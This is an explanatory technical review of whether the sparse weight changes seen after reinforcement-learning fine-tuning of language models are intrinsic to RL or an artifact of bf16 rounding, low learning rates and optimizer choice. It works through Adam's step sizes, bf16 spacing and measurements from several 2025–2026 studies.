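# Whether the sparsity of reinforcement-learning weight updates is an artifact of number formats and training settings

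## How weights are stored, updated and compared

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and then adjust them by fine-tuning. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the weights are shifted to make high-scoring answers more likely. RL takes a great deal of computing and brings large gains in mathematics and programming, yet most weights look the same before and after an RL run. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that only 5 to 30 percent had changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call it a paradox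 that a process that takes so much computing and is so effective should change so little.

How to read that result depends mostly on the number format in which weights are stored and the size of each training update.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers that somebody supplies. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$; the RL literature calls the model, seen this way, a policy. SFT raises the probability of the supplied answers by minimizing

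$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the source of the examples. RL draws the answers from the model itself and gives each one a weight:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\right].$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A better-than-average answer has a positive advantage and becomes more probable, while a worse one becomes less probable. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares these two losses to isolate two differences between them, namely where the answers come from and whether training can directly make a bad answer less probable.

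Near-policy data is text to which the current model already assigns high probability, such as its own samples. RL methods that train on fresh samples from the model therefore use near-policy data. SFT usually does not, but it can, for example when its training examples are the model's own correct answers.

Four algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and it trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network, instead scoring each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, and samples no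 new answers. This is unusual for RL, but Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL.

### KL divergence and the reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In RL fine-tuning the first distribution is usually that of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the second that of a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a copy of the model as it stood before the run:

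$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and training moves the split to 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) if the trained model comes first in the formula, and about 0.51 if the reference model does. Papers that report "the KL" do not all use the same order. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, mainly put the reference model first.

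A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, with $\beta = 0$ in DAPO. The penalty acts on output probabilities and does not directly limit any individual weight. Two networks with quite different weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and a small change to certain weights can alter the outputs a lot.

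### Why Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate

At each optimizer step $t$, the training software computes a gradient $g_t$ for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts $\eta g_t$ from the weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A gradient ten times as large therefore changes the weight by ten times as much.

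Adam works differently, and most RL fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Common defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so the second average has a much longer memory. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The change to the weight is

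$$\Delta w_t = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

The scale of the gradients cancels out of this fraction, since multiplying every gradient by a thousand multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a thousand. On the first step, $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$ unless the gradient is so small that $\epsilon$ matters. If the gradient stays constant, the ratio keeps a magnitude of one for the whole run.

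Real gradients fluctuate from batch to batch. When a gradient's sign keeps flipping, its values cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the step falls well below $\eta$. Steps above $\eta$ are rarer. They occur when large gradients follow a long run of small ones, because the first average reacts faster than the second. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that a step can never exceed $10\eta$ at the default settings, or about $1.41\eta$ with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common choice for language models. In an attempt to approach the $10\eta$ bound, the paper used an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones and reached $6.57\eta$.

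They expect the ratio to stay near one during RL, but this is an inference because they did not measure it in an RL run. Singh (2026) fine-tuned robot-control models and reports in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that most AdamW steps are much smaller than the learning rate $\eta$, which is probably best read as the scale of the larger steps. In RL fine-tuning, $\eta$ is often around $10^{-6}$.

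### The bf16 number format

bf16 (short for bfloat16) stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, the binary digits after the leading 1. With sign bit $s$, exponent field $E$ and mantissa bits $f_1$ to $f_7$, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 1.f_1 f_2 \ldots f_7 \times 2^{E-127}.$$

The bf16 format stores a number in base-two scientific notation with very few digits. The 32-bit format fp32 also has eight exponent bits, so it covers the same range, but its 23 mantissa bits give it much finer steps. Developers accept the coarser steps of bf16 because it halves the memory for each number and AI chips multiply matrices much faster in bf16 than in fp32.

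Seven mantissa bits give $2^7 = 128$ evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 1 and 2, the spacing is 1/128, or about 0.0078. Between 8 and 16, the 128 values cover a range eight times as wide, so the spacing is 0.0625. In general, neighbouring values near a weight $w$ are $2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$ apart, where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

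A weight of 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156). The spacing between representable values in that range is $2^{-14}$, about $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and half the spacing is about $3.05 \times 10^{-5}$. The table applies the same arithmetic to other magnitudes, following the worked examples in Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026). TRL is the company's open-source training library.

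| Weight | Spacing in bf16 | Half the spacing | Spacing relative to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.78% |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | 0.49% |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.0000305 | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 0.76% |

The spacing is always between about 0.39 and 0.78 percent of the weight. A weight of 0.01 is a realistic example because Miahi and Belilovsky measured median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177 in five models from three families.

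Software that converts an fp32 number to bf16 normally picks the nearest bf16 value. The fp32 numbers that round to a given bf16 value form its rounding cell, which (except at powers of two) extends half the gap between neighboring bf16 values to either side. The bf16 value nearest to 0.01 is roughly 0.010010, and its cell runs from about 0.009979 to 0.010040. An absorbed update is one that leaves the weight inside its current cell, so the bf16 value does not change. In this example, the distance from the middle of the cell to its edge is about thirty times a single Adam step of $10^{-6}$.

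### Master weights and the bf16 copy

An absorbed update may still have an effect later, depending on where the optimizer writes it. Mixed-precision training, the standard practice, keeps two versions of every weight. The optimizer adds its updates to fp32 master weights, which *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) calls "shadow weights". After each step, the software rounds the master weights to make a new bf16 copy, which it uses to compute the model's outputs and the next gradients.

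In RL, the bf16 copy also generates the answers on which the model trains. A separate inference program usually runs this copy, using rounded weights it receives from the trainer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined six open-source RL frameworks and found that all of them make the copy by rounding to the nearest value.

Developers usually start such a run from a bf16 checkpoint (a saved set of weights), so each master weight begins exactly on a bf16 value, in the middle of its cell. If a weight is near 0.01 and Adam increases it by $10^{-6}$ at every step, its bf16 copy stays the same for the first thirty steps while the master weight moves. At about the thirty-first step, the master weight crosses the edge of the cell and the bf16 copy jumps by a full spacing, $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Rounding delays the updates here but does not erase them.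 If the updates alternated in direction, or the run ended at step 25, the bf16 copy would never change.

Pure bf16 training has no master weights. The optimizer adds each update directly to the bf16 weight and immediately rounds the sum. The weight near 0.01 rounds back to the same value after every step, so absorbed updates never accumulate, and even thirty thousand updates of $10^{-6}$ leave it unchanged. According to Singh, rounding erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it erases updates of up to 1/256, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two.

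In a small RL experiment, Hugging Face trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a task that rewarded only short answers. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the run converged with fp32 weights and bf16 computation but failed to converge when the weights were also stored in bf16. The pure bf16 run did converge when the learning rate was ten times higher. The task was chosen because any working RL algorithm should solve it within a handful of steps, so the result is little guide to how much bf16 storage would hurt ordinary training.

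Some models are still trained in pure bf16, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Singh audited 12 open codebases for vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions, and found default or documented recipes for pure bf16 training in nine of them. Most of those recipes are supervised, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is in language-model RL, but it is a reason to check whether a given sparsity figure comes from pure bf16 training.

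### Three ways to count unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the share of a model's weights that training leaves unchanged, or one minus the fraction that changed. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the lists of weights before and after, and each has $n$ entries, then

$$\text{update sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The term describes the change and not the model: a network without a single zero among its weights can still have a very sparse update. "Unchanged" also needs a rule, since some researchers require identical bits and others ignore very small differences.

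The formula doesn't specify which two versions of the model to compare. Mukherjee and colleagues compare the published versions from before and after RL, which gives endpoint sparsity. Because developers usually publish the bf16 copy, endpoint sparsity normally refers to bf16 values.

Miahi and Belilovsky instead measure per-step sparsity by comparing the bf16 copies from two consecutive optimizer steps, and find about 99 percent of the values identical. This matters to engineers because the trainer would otherwise have to send every weight to the inference program after each step, which is 14 gigabytes in bf16 for a model with 7 billion weights. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) also reports about 99 percent, with a worst case of 98 percent. *Delta Weight Sync*, a documentation page for verl, another RL framework, reports that more than 99 percent of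 values are unchanged at typical learning rates. Both frameworks now offer a mode that sends only the values that changed.

Per-step sparsity does not determine endpoint sparsity. For example, if exactly 1 percent of the bf16 values change at each step of a 400-step run, endpoint sparsity can be 99 percent when the same values change every time. If each step changes a random 1 percent instead, fewer than 2 percent of the values never change. A weight can also change and later return to its starting value, in which case a comparison of endpoints counts it as unchanged.

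Real runs fall somewhere in between. Nazemi and colleagues tracked the first four steps of an RL run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They found that 99.42 percent of the bf16 values still equalled their starting values after one step, and 98.84 percent after four. The number of changed weights therefore doubled between the first step and the fourth, rather than quadrupling. This would happen if later steps changed many of the same weights or if they were smaller than the first, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

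Master-weight sparsity applies the same formula to the fp32 master weights, either between consecutive steps or between the start and end of a run. It can be near zero even when the bf16 figure is near 100 percent. In Singh's supervised runs on a small robot-control model, a single step left at most 0.2 percent of the weights unchanged when the optimizer wrote to fp32, compared with at least 79 percent when it wrote to bf16. For RL on language models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, which also suggests low master-weight sparsity. Anyone who has only the published bf16 files cannot compute the master-weight figure.

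Researchers explain the unchanged weights in three ways. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that RL really does change only a small part of the model, mainly because it trains on near-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to bf16, which rounds away very small updates. Zhu and colleagues agree that bf16 hides small updates, but argue that the visible changes occur in a real pattern set by the pretrained model's structure.

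## The view that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the model

In a paper posted in May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an RL run concentrates its changes in a subnetwork, the set of weights that count as changed at the end, and that the remaining weights play almost no part. They present this as a property of RL itself, regardless of the algorithm or model.

### The comparison of published checkpoints

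For their main result, Mukherjee and colleagues computed endpoint sparsity by comparing each model, which another group had published on Hugging Face, with the version from just before its RL stage. All the models were in bf16. The researchers counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$, PyTorch's default tolerance for checking gradients. This rule hides some real changes in very small weights.

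The ten models were trained with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Of the other four, KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, while ORPO and SimPO are similar to DPO but need no reference model. The fourth, PRIME, samples new answers and rewards their intermediate steps as well as the final result.

| Algorithm | Model after RL | Trains on its own fresh samples | Weights unchanged |
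|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | no | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | no | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta 7B | no | 76.9% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | no | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | no | 81.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | yes | 80.8% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | no | 86.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | yes | 77.0% |

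DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model, without an SFT stage, for more than 8,000 steps. Its 86.0 percent update sparsity is therefore hard to attribute to earlier fine-tuning or to a short run.

Mukherjee and colleagues then applied the same count to the SFT stages of Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 70B and Eurus-2 7B, and found only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged. The RL stages of the same models left 81.4, 95.2 and 77.0 percent unchanged. This is the best evidence in the paper, because each comparison uses the same model, number format and tolerance. A coarse format alone therefore cannot explain the gap, though the cause could be a difference in learning rate or training data rather than RL itself.

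The range of 68.5 to 96.0 percent is not firm. A longer list in the paper's appendix, which uses the same tolerance, includes a second ORPO model at 53.2 percent. The table gives 86.5 percent for its SimPO model, but the appendix gives 76.4 percent for that model and 86.5 percent for a related one. Six of the table's ten models also learned from fixed data. If RL includes only methods that sample fresh answers, four models remain, and they range from 68.5 to 86.0 percent.

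Later measurements support the contrast with SFT better than they support the exact range. Zhu and colleagues, who used a counting rule designed for bf16, found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RL and typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. Their lowest RL figure, 36.3 percent, is for NV-ProRL-v2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, so by this count RL changed most of that model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of how to merge RL-trained models, again used bf16 and the $10^{-5}$ tolerance and found that RL changed fewer weights than SFT regardless of the RL algorithm.

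### Where the changes fall

The models in these studies are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several weight matrices. If RL changed only a few layers, developers could save computation by training just those. Mukherjee and colleagues checked for this in a DPO model and a PRIME model and found roughly the same sparsity in nearly every layer and every type of matrix. The exception was the layer normalization weights, a small set that rescales the signals passing through the network and that hardly changed.

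Rounding could account for this exception. Layer-normalization weights start pretraining at 1, and many stay far above the median weight of about 0.01. A weight near 1 has to move by about 0.0039, half the bf16 spacing, before its bf16 copy changes. That would take about 3,900 Adam steps of $10^{-6}$, all in the same direction, which is more steps than most runs have.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates. An update is the difference between a weight matrix after RL and the same matrix before it. Its rank is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, forces this rank to be small. In the four RL models they tested, the average rank was between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. They conclude that RL changes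 a small share of the weights, but that these changes span almost the full space open to each matrix.

However, scattered changes can be expected to have high rank. A large matrix with nonzero values at a random 5 percent of its positions almost always has full rank. Rounding also tends to raise the rank because it acts on each entry separately. A low-rank update in fp32 can leave irregularly scattered changes in bf16, which will usually have high rank. The measurement shows that the visible changes are not confined to a few directions, but the underlying fp32 update could still be low-rank.

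### The PRIME run

Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints to separate weights that never moved from weights that moved and came back. About 72 percent of the weights never differed from their starting values. Another 8 percent changed but returned to their starting values, which the researchers attribute to updates that cancelled out. The remaining 20 percent, which the researchers describe as consistently updated, make up the subnetwork.

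On average, only 7 percent of the model's weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. At most about a third of the subnetwork can therefore have changed in a typical interval, so "consistently" cannot mean "constantly" here.

The label "never updated" is also uncertain, because the paper treats a weight as having had a nonzero gradient only if its value visibly differs between checkpoints, and checkpoints do not record gradients. A weight could have changed and returned to its earlier value between two checkpoints, or its fp32 master weight could have changed at every step while still rounding to the same bf16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a paper on sending weights efficiently from trainer to inference program, recorded both the bf16 and fp32 copies during RL on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Across five RL settings, 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the bf16 values stayed the same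 at each update, while more than 99.4 percent of the fp32 master weights changed. These are per-step figures from a different model, so they do not establish what happened in the PRIME run, but they make it likely that many of its "never updated" weights received updates throughout.

### The argument that sparsity is intrinsic to RL

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that update sparsity is "intrinsic to RL training rather than a result of design artifacts". Sparse updates appear under seven algorithms and in several model families, with and without a preceding SFT stage, so no single recipe seems responsible. Every run used full fine-tuning, which leaves all weights free to change, and no run's objective included a term that rewards leaving weights unchanged. SFT meets the same conditions but produces dense updates, so fine-tuning a large model does not by itself explain the sparsity.

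Two further results persuade proponents of this view that the subnetwork of changed weights is a real structure. Separate runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights, and training only the subnetwork produces almost the same model as training all the weights.

The paper attributes the sparsity mainly to near-policy data, since a model that learns from text it already finds probable should need little adjustment. In its tests, KL penalties and gradient clipping (a cap on the overall size of each update) made little difference. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with calling the sparsity "intrinsic". In the paper's own experiments, SFT on near-policy data produced sparse updates, and DPO on unfamiliar data produced dense ones. If the explanation is right, sparsity is a property of near-policy training in general, and RL shows it because RL usually trains on near-policy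 data.

Shenfeld and colleagues, and Miahi and Belilovsky, argue that something in the training setup could promote sparsity even though no term in the objective does. Rounding to bf16 affected all ten models, so finding sparsity across different algorithms does not rule out rounding as a cause.

Miahi and Belilovsky use the learning rate to explain why rounding makes RL updates sparse but leaves SFT updates in the same number format dense. In their GRPO experiments, learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made training unstable. Developers therefore usually run RL at lower rates than SFT, and at those rates most updates are too small to change the rounded weights. If this explanation is right, sparsity does regularly accompany RL, but a developer who could safely run RL at a higher rate would see much less of it.

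Zhu and colleagues dispute the idea that RL does not act on the unchanged weights. In their view, RL updates some weights more than others, and bf16 makes the weights with smaller updates appear unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that fully controlled experiments were too expensive, so they relied partly on public checkpoints and could not always find out how these had been trained. They also acknowledge that varying one factor at a time in their own runs could miss causes that act only in combination, and that every model they examined might be undertrained, although they consider this unlikely. They did not vary the number format or the learning rate, the two factors on which the rounding explanation depends.

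### The authors' later position on precision

The abstract in the programme of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, still describes the sparsity as intrinsic, as Mukherjee and colleagues first did. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply on precision in *Do We Need Adam?*. They write that gradients computed with unlimited precision would be very unlikely to be sparse. They attribute the observed sparsity to a combination of many near-zero updates and rounding, which suppresses those updates when the optimizer applies them. They thus concede much of the view that the sparsity comes from rounding, but still claim that RL's updates are unusually small.

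The paper's experiments replace AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, AdamW left 91.3 percent of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99 percent. Performance was almost identical, with average scores of 69.5 and 70.0 over six benchmarks when the models could write long answers. Results from two intermediate optimizers suggest that the difference in unchanged weights comes from Adam's separate scaling for each weight. RMSProp, which keeps that scaling but drops the running average of the gradient, left 86.5 percent unchanged. SGD with a running average of the gradient again left 99.99 percent unchanged.

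The separate scaling therefore seems to determine how many weights visibly change. The researchers conjecture that Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients and so pushes more of them past the rounding threshold. The result strengthens the original claim in one respect, since RL can evidently improve a model while visibly changing far fewer weights than the 5 to 30 percent reported in the 2025 paper. But those percentages are not a fixed property of RL, because changing the optimizer alters the share of changed weights several hundredfold.

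Small gradients cannot fully explain small updates under Adam, because Adam cancels out their scale. *Do We Need Adam?* also compares the direction of each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. The paper uses this result to argue that the running average is of little use in RL, but the result also suggests a better explanation for the small updates, and so for sparsity.

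Suppose a weight's gradients are independent from step to step and average zero. After $N$ Adam steps, its typical distance from the start is about $\eta\sqrt{N}$, compared with $\eta N$ if every step went in the same direction. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and 1,000 steps, those distances are about 0.00003 and 0.001. For weights of 0.01, a typical distance of 0.00003 is about half the bf16 spacing, so roughly a third of them would end the run with a different bf16 value. A distance of 0.001 is about sixteen spacings, so all of them would end with a different value.

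This calculation is idealized. The cosine similarity describes the whole gradient, not each weight, and 0.997 is surprisingly high for training on random batches. But if RL gradients vary in direction this much more than SFT gradients do, RL would leave more bf16 values unchanged even at the same learning rate. Rounding and low learning rates alone would not explain that difference.

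## The view that rounding produces the sparsity

In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues tested sparse updates as one possible explanation for why models forget less of what they could already do in RL than in SFT. Training in bf16 produced sparse updates, but the same training in fp32, a finer number format, gave identical performance with no sparsity. They concluded that RL's updates are often too small to change a bf16 value, so rounding makes a dense update look sparse.

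### The float32 experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues describe this result in a single paragraph, without sparsity percentages or benchmark scores for the two formats. They do not name the task or the model, though the model may have been Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO in their main language-model experiments. Their table of possible predictors of forgetting has no value for sparsity. Singh, who cites the experiment, also notes the missing numbers.

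It is also unclear whether the bf16 runs kept fp32 master weights. If they did not, rounding permanently discarded every update too small to change a bf16 weight, so the experiment is a poor guide to mixed-precision runs, where small updates accumulate in the master weights.

Simple arithmetic predicts the lack of sparsity in float32. For a weight of 0.01, half the float32 spacing is about $4.7 \times 10^{-10}$, and an Adam step of $10^{-6}$ is about two thousand times larger, so almost any weight that receives a gradient will change. The identical performance suggests that RL does not depend on most of the bf16 weights staying unchanged. But without scores or the number of runs, we cannot tell how close the performance was.

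Miahi and Belilovsky later cited the float32 result to support their own explanation but did not repeat the experiment. Several groups tested the idea differently, by keeping fp32 master weights during an RL run and counting the changes in both those weights and the bf16 copy. This is a better test than comparing two separate runs, because both counts come from the same run and only the format differs.

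### How large an update must be to survive rounding

In February 2026, Miahi and Belilovsky calculated which updates should be lost to rounding. If a weight starts in the middle of its rounding cell, an update must exceed half the local bf16 spacing to change the weight's bf16 value. They approximate this threshold as $|w|/256$.

The next step is to compare the threshold with the size of an Adam step, which is usually about the learning rate $\eta$ and at most $10\eta$ at the default settings. The upper limit follows from the different memories of Adam's two running averages. Once a run is well under way, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in $\hat m_t$, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in $\hat v_t$. The second average forgets more slowly, so for older gradients the second weight is larger relative to the first. Every squared gradient therefore counts at least one hundredth as much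 in $\hat v_t$ as the gradient itself counts in $\hat m_t$. Since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average,

$$\hat v_t \ge \frac{\hat m_t^2}{100}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|\hat m_t|}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \le 10.$$

A sharper calculation in the same paper lowers the limit to about $7.3\eta$.

If a typical update has size $\eta$, weights smaller than about $256\eta$ are the most likely to change in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which gives a threshold of about $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$. They then measured how many weights in five models are larger than that.

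| Model | Median weight magnitude | Weights above $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0114 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0177 | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0121 | 96.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0098 | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0099 | 94.8% |

The scale is approximate because the bf16 spacing changes only at powers of two. The exact cutoff for an update of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ is $2^{-10}$, or about $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which would lower the percentages in the table by about one point. Even if every update reached the limit of $10\eta$, the cutoff would be about 0.0078, which is below the median weight in all five models, so more than half of the weights would still keep their bf16 values on the first step.

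A weight near 0.01 must move about $3.05 \times 10^{-5}$ from its starting value, half the spacing between neighboring bf16 values, before it rounds to a different one. An Adam step of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ covers about a tenth of that distance, and even the largest possible step, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, falls just short. For a weight of 0.0005, the distance is only about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, so a single ordinary step of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ changes its bf16 value.

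Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the size of Adam's steps during RL in *AuroraRL*, a paper on a system for RL over ordinary internet connections. To see what the bf16 copy misses, they also saved the fp32 master weights of Qwen3-8B at consecutive steps. In one step, 14.9 percent of the master weights did not change, 2.5 percent changed by up to $10^{-7}$, 82.6 percent changed by between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and only 0.014 percent changed by more. The paper's sparsity runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If this run did too, nearly all the nonzero steps were between a tenth of the learning rate and the full learning rate, and the theoretical limit of $10\eta$ hardly matters in practice.

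Ruan and colleagues do not explain the 14.9 percent of weights that did not change. Some may belong to the token embedding table, where a row can receive no gradient if its token does not appear in the training batch.

Only 1.27 percent of the master weights that moved also changed in bf16. For virtually all the others, the update was smaller than half the local bf16 spacing, as expected from the threshold.

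Gao and Gao checked whether the threshold also predicts the right number of changes. They measured the distribution of Adam's steps while training Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and calculated from it that 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the bf16 values should change at each step. The measured share was 0.4 to 0.5 percent. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since few explanations of the sparsity would also predict how many values change.

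### Dense gradients, few visible changes

Miahi and Belilovsky also tested a simpler explanation, that most weights stay the same because RL gives them no gradient. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of the five models with GRPO on competition mathematics problems for 400 steps, with four random seeds. They set the KL penalty and weight decay to zero so that neither could keep the weights from changing.

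Fewer than 1 percent of the gradients were exactly zero, in every model and throughout training. Yet per-step sparsity in bf16 averaged about 99 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over the run. Even the step with the most changes left more than 98 percent of the values the same.

In an appendix, Miahi and Belilovsky call these main measurements "pure BF16 results". If that is accurate, the runs had no master weights, so the paper's check with fp32 master weights is important. For that check, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in mixed precision, again with four seeds, and compared the bf16 copies from consecutive steps. Storing the weights more precisely did not make the changes in the bf16 copy denser. Per-step sparsity stayed above 99.4 percent while accuracy on held-out problems rose steadily.

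These measurements add to the doubt about the weights that Mukherjee and colleagues called "never updated", because an unchanged bf16 value is poor evidence that the gradient was zero. Miahi and Belilovsky report that gradients too small for Adam to act on are rare, and that gradients that change sign and cancel out are moderately common. They identify the size of the weights and the low learning rate as the main causes of unchanged values.

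However, a gradient can be nonzero and still have almost no effect on the loss, as with a gradient of $10^{-12}$. Updates in fp32 are also dense partly because Adam scales many small gradients into steps of nearly full size. Dense updates therefore show that the optimizer moves almost every weight, but not that the model needs all of those movements. Proponents of the subnetwork view can accept that every weight moves and still hold that a small share of the movements accounts for most of the improvement from training.

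### The same updates in different formats

*SparseRL-Sync*, from May 2026, has the most systematic comparison of bf16 and fp32, covering five RL settings on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Three of the settings used different algorithms, which were GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. In the asynchronous setting, the model generated answers while training continued, and in the agentic setting it worked as an agent.

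| RL setting | bf16 values that changed | fp32 master weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.60% | 99.47% |
| GRPO | 0.61% | 99.46% |
| GSPO | 0.60% | 99.47% |
| Asynchronous | 0.60% | 99.44% |
| Agentic | 0.70% | 99.68% |

Both columns describe the same training steps, so the algorithm, the data and the learning rate cannot explain the difference between them. The two copies differ only by the conversion from fp32 to bf16. If sparsity meant that the optimizer left most weights unchanged, the values in the right-hand column would also be small.

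*SparseRL-Sync* extends the comparison to FP16 and FP8 in a GRPO run. FP16 uses 16 bits like bf16, but has more mantissa bits and a much smaller range. FP8 is a family of 8-bit formats with coarser steps than either.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Values that changed at each update |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The fewer mantissa bits a format has, the fewer values change, so the number of weights changed by a step can only be stated for a particular format. Miahi and Belilovsky had projected the same trend from their threshold, with about 99.7 percent of weights unchanged per step in FP8. The measured figure was 99.93 percent.

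FP16 values are spaced eight times as closely as bf16 values over most of the relevant range, but only about four times as many weights changed with FP16. One would expect the number of changes to be strictly proportional to the fineness of the format only if the master weights were spread evenly across their rounding cells. That is unlikely early in a run that starts from a bf16 checkpoint, because every master weight begins in the middle of its cell.

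Gao and Gao kept bf16 but replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds each master weight up or down at random, with the nearer bf16 value more likely. Under this rule, 2 to 15 percent of the bf16 values changed at each step, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 percent under ordinary rounding. The higher figures overstate how much the weights moved, since a master weight between two bf16 values can round differently from one step to the next without changing. But the learning rate and number format were the same in both cases, so the rounding rule evidently has a large effect on how many bf16 values change.

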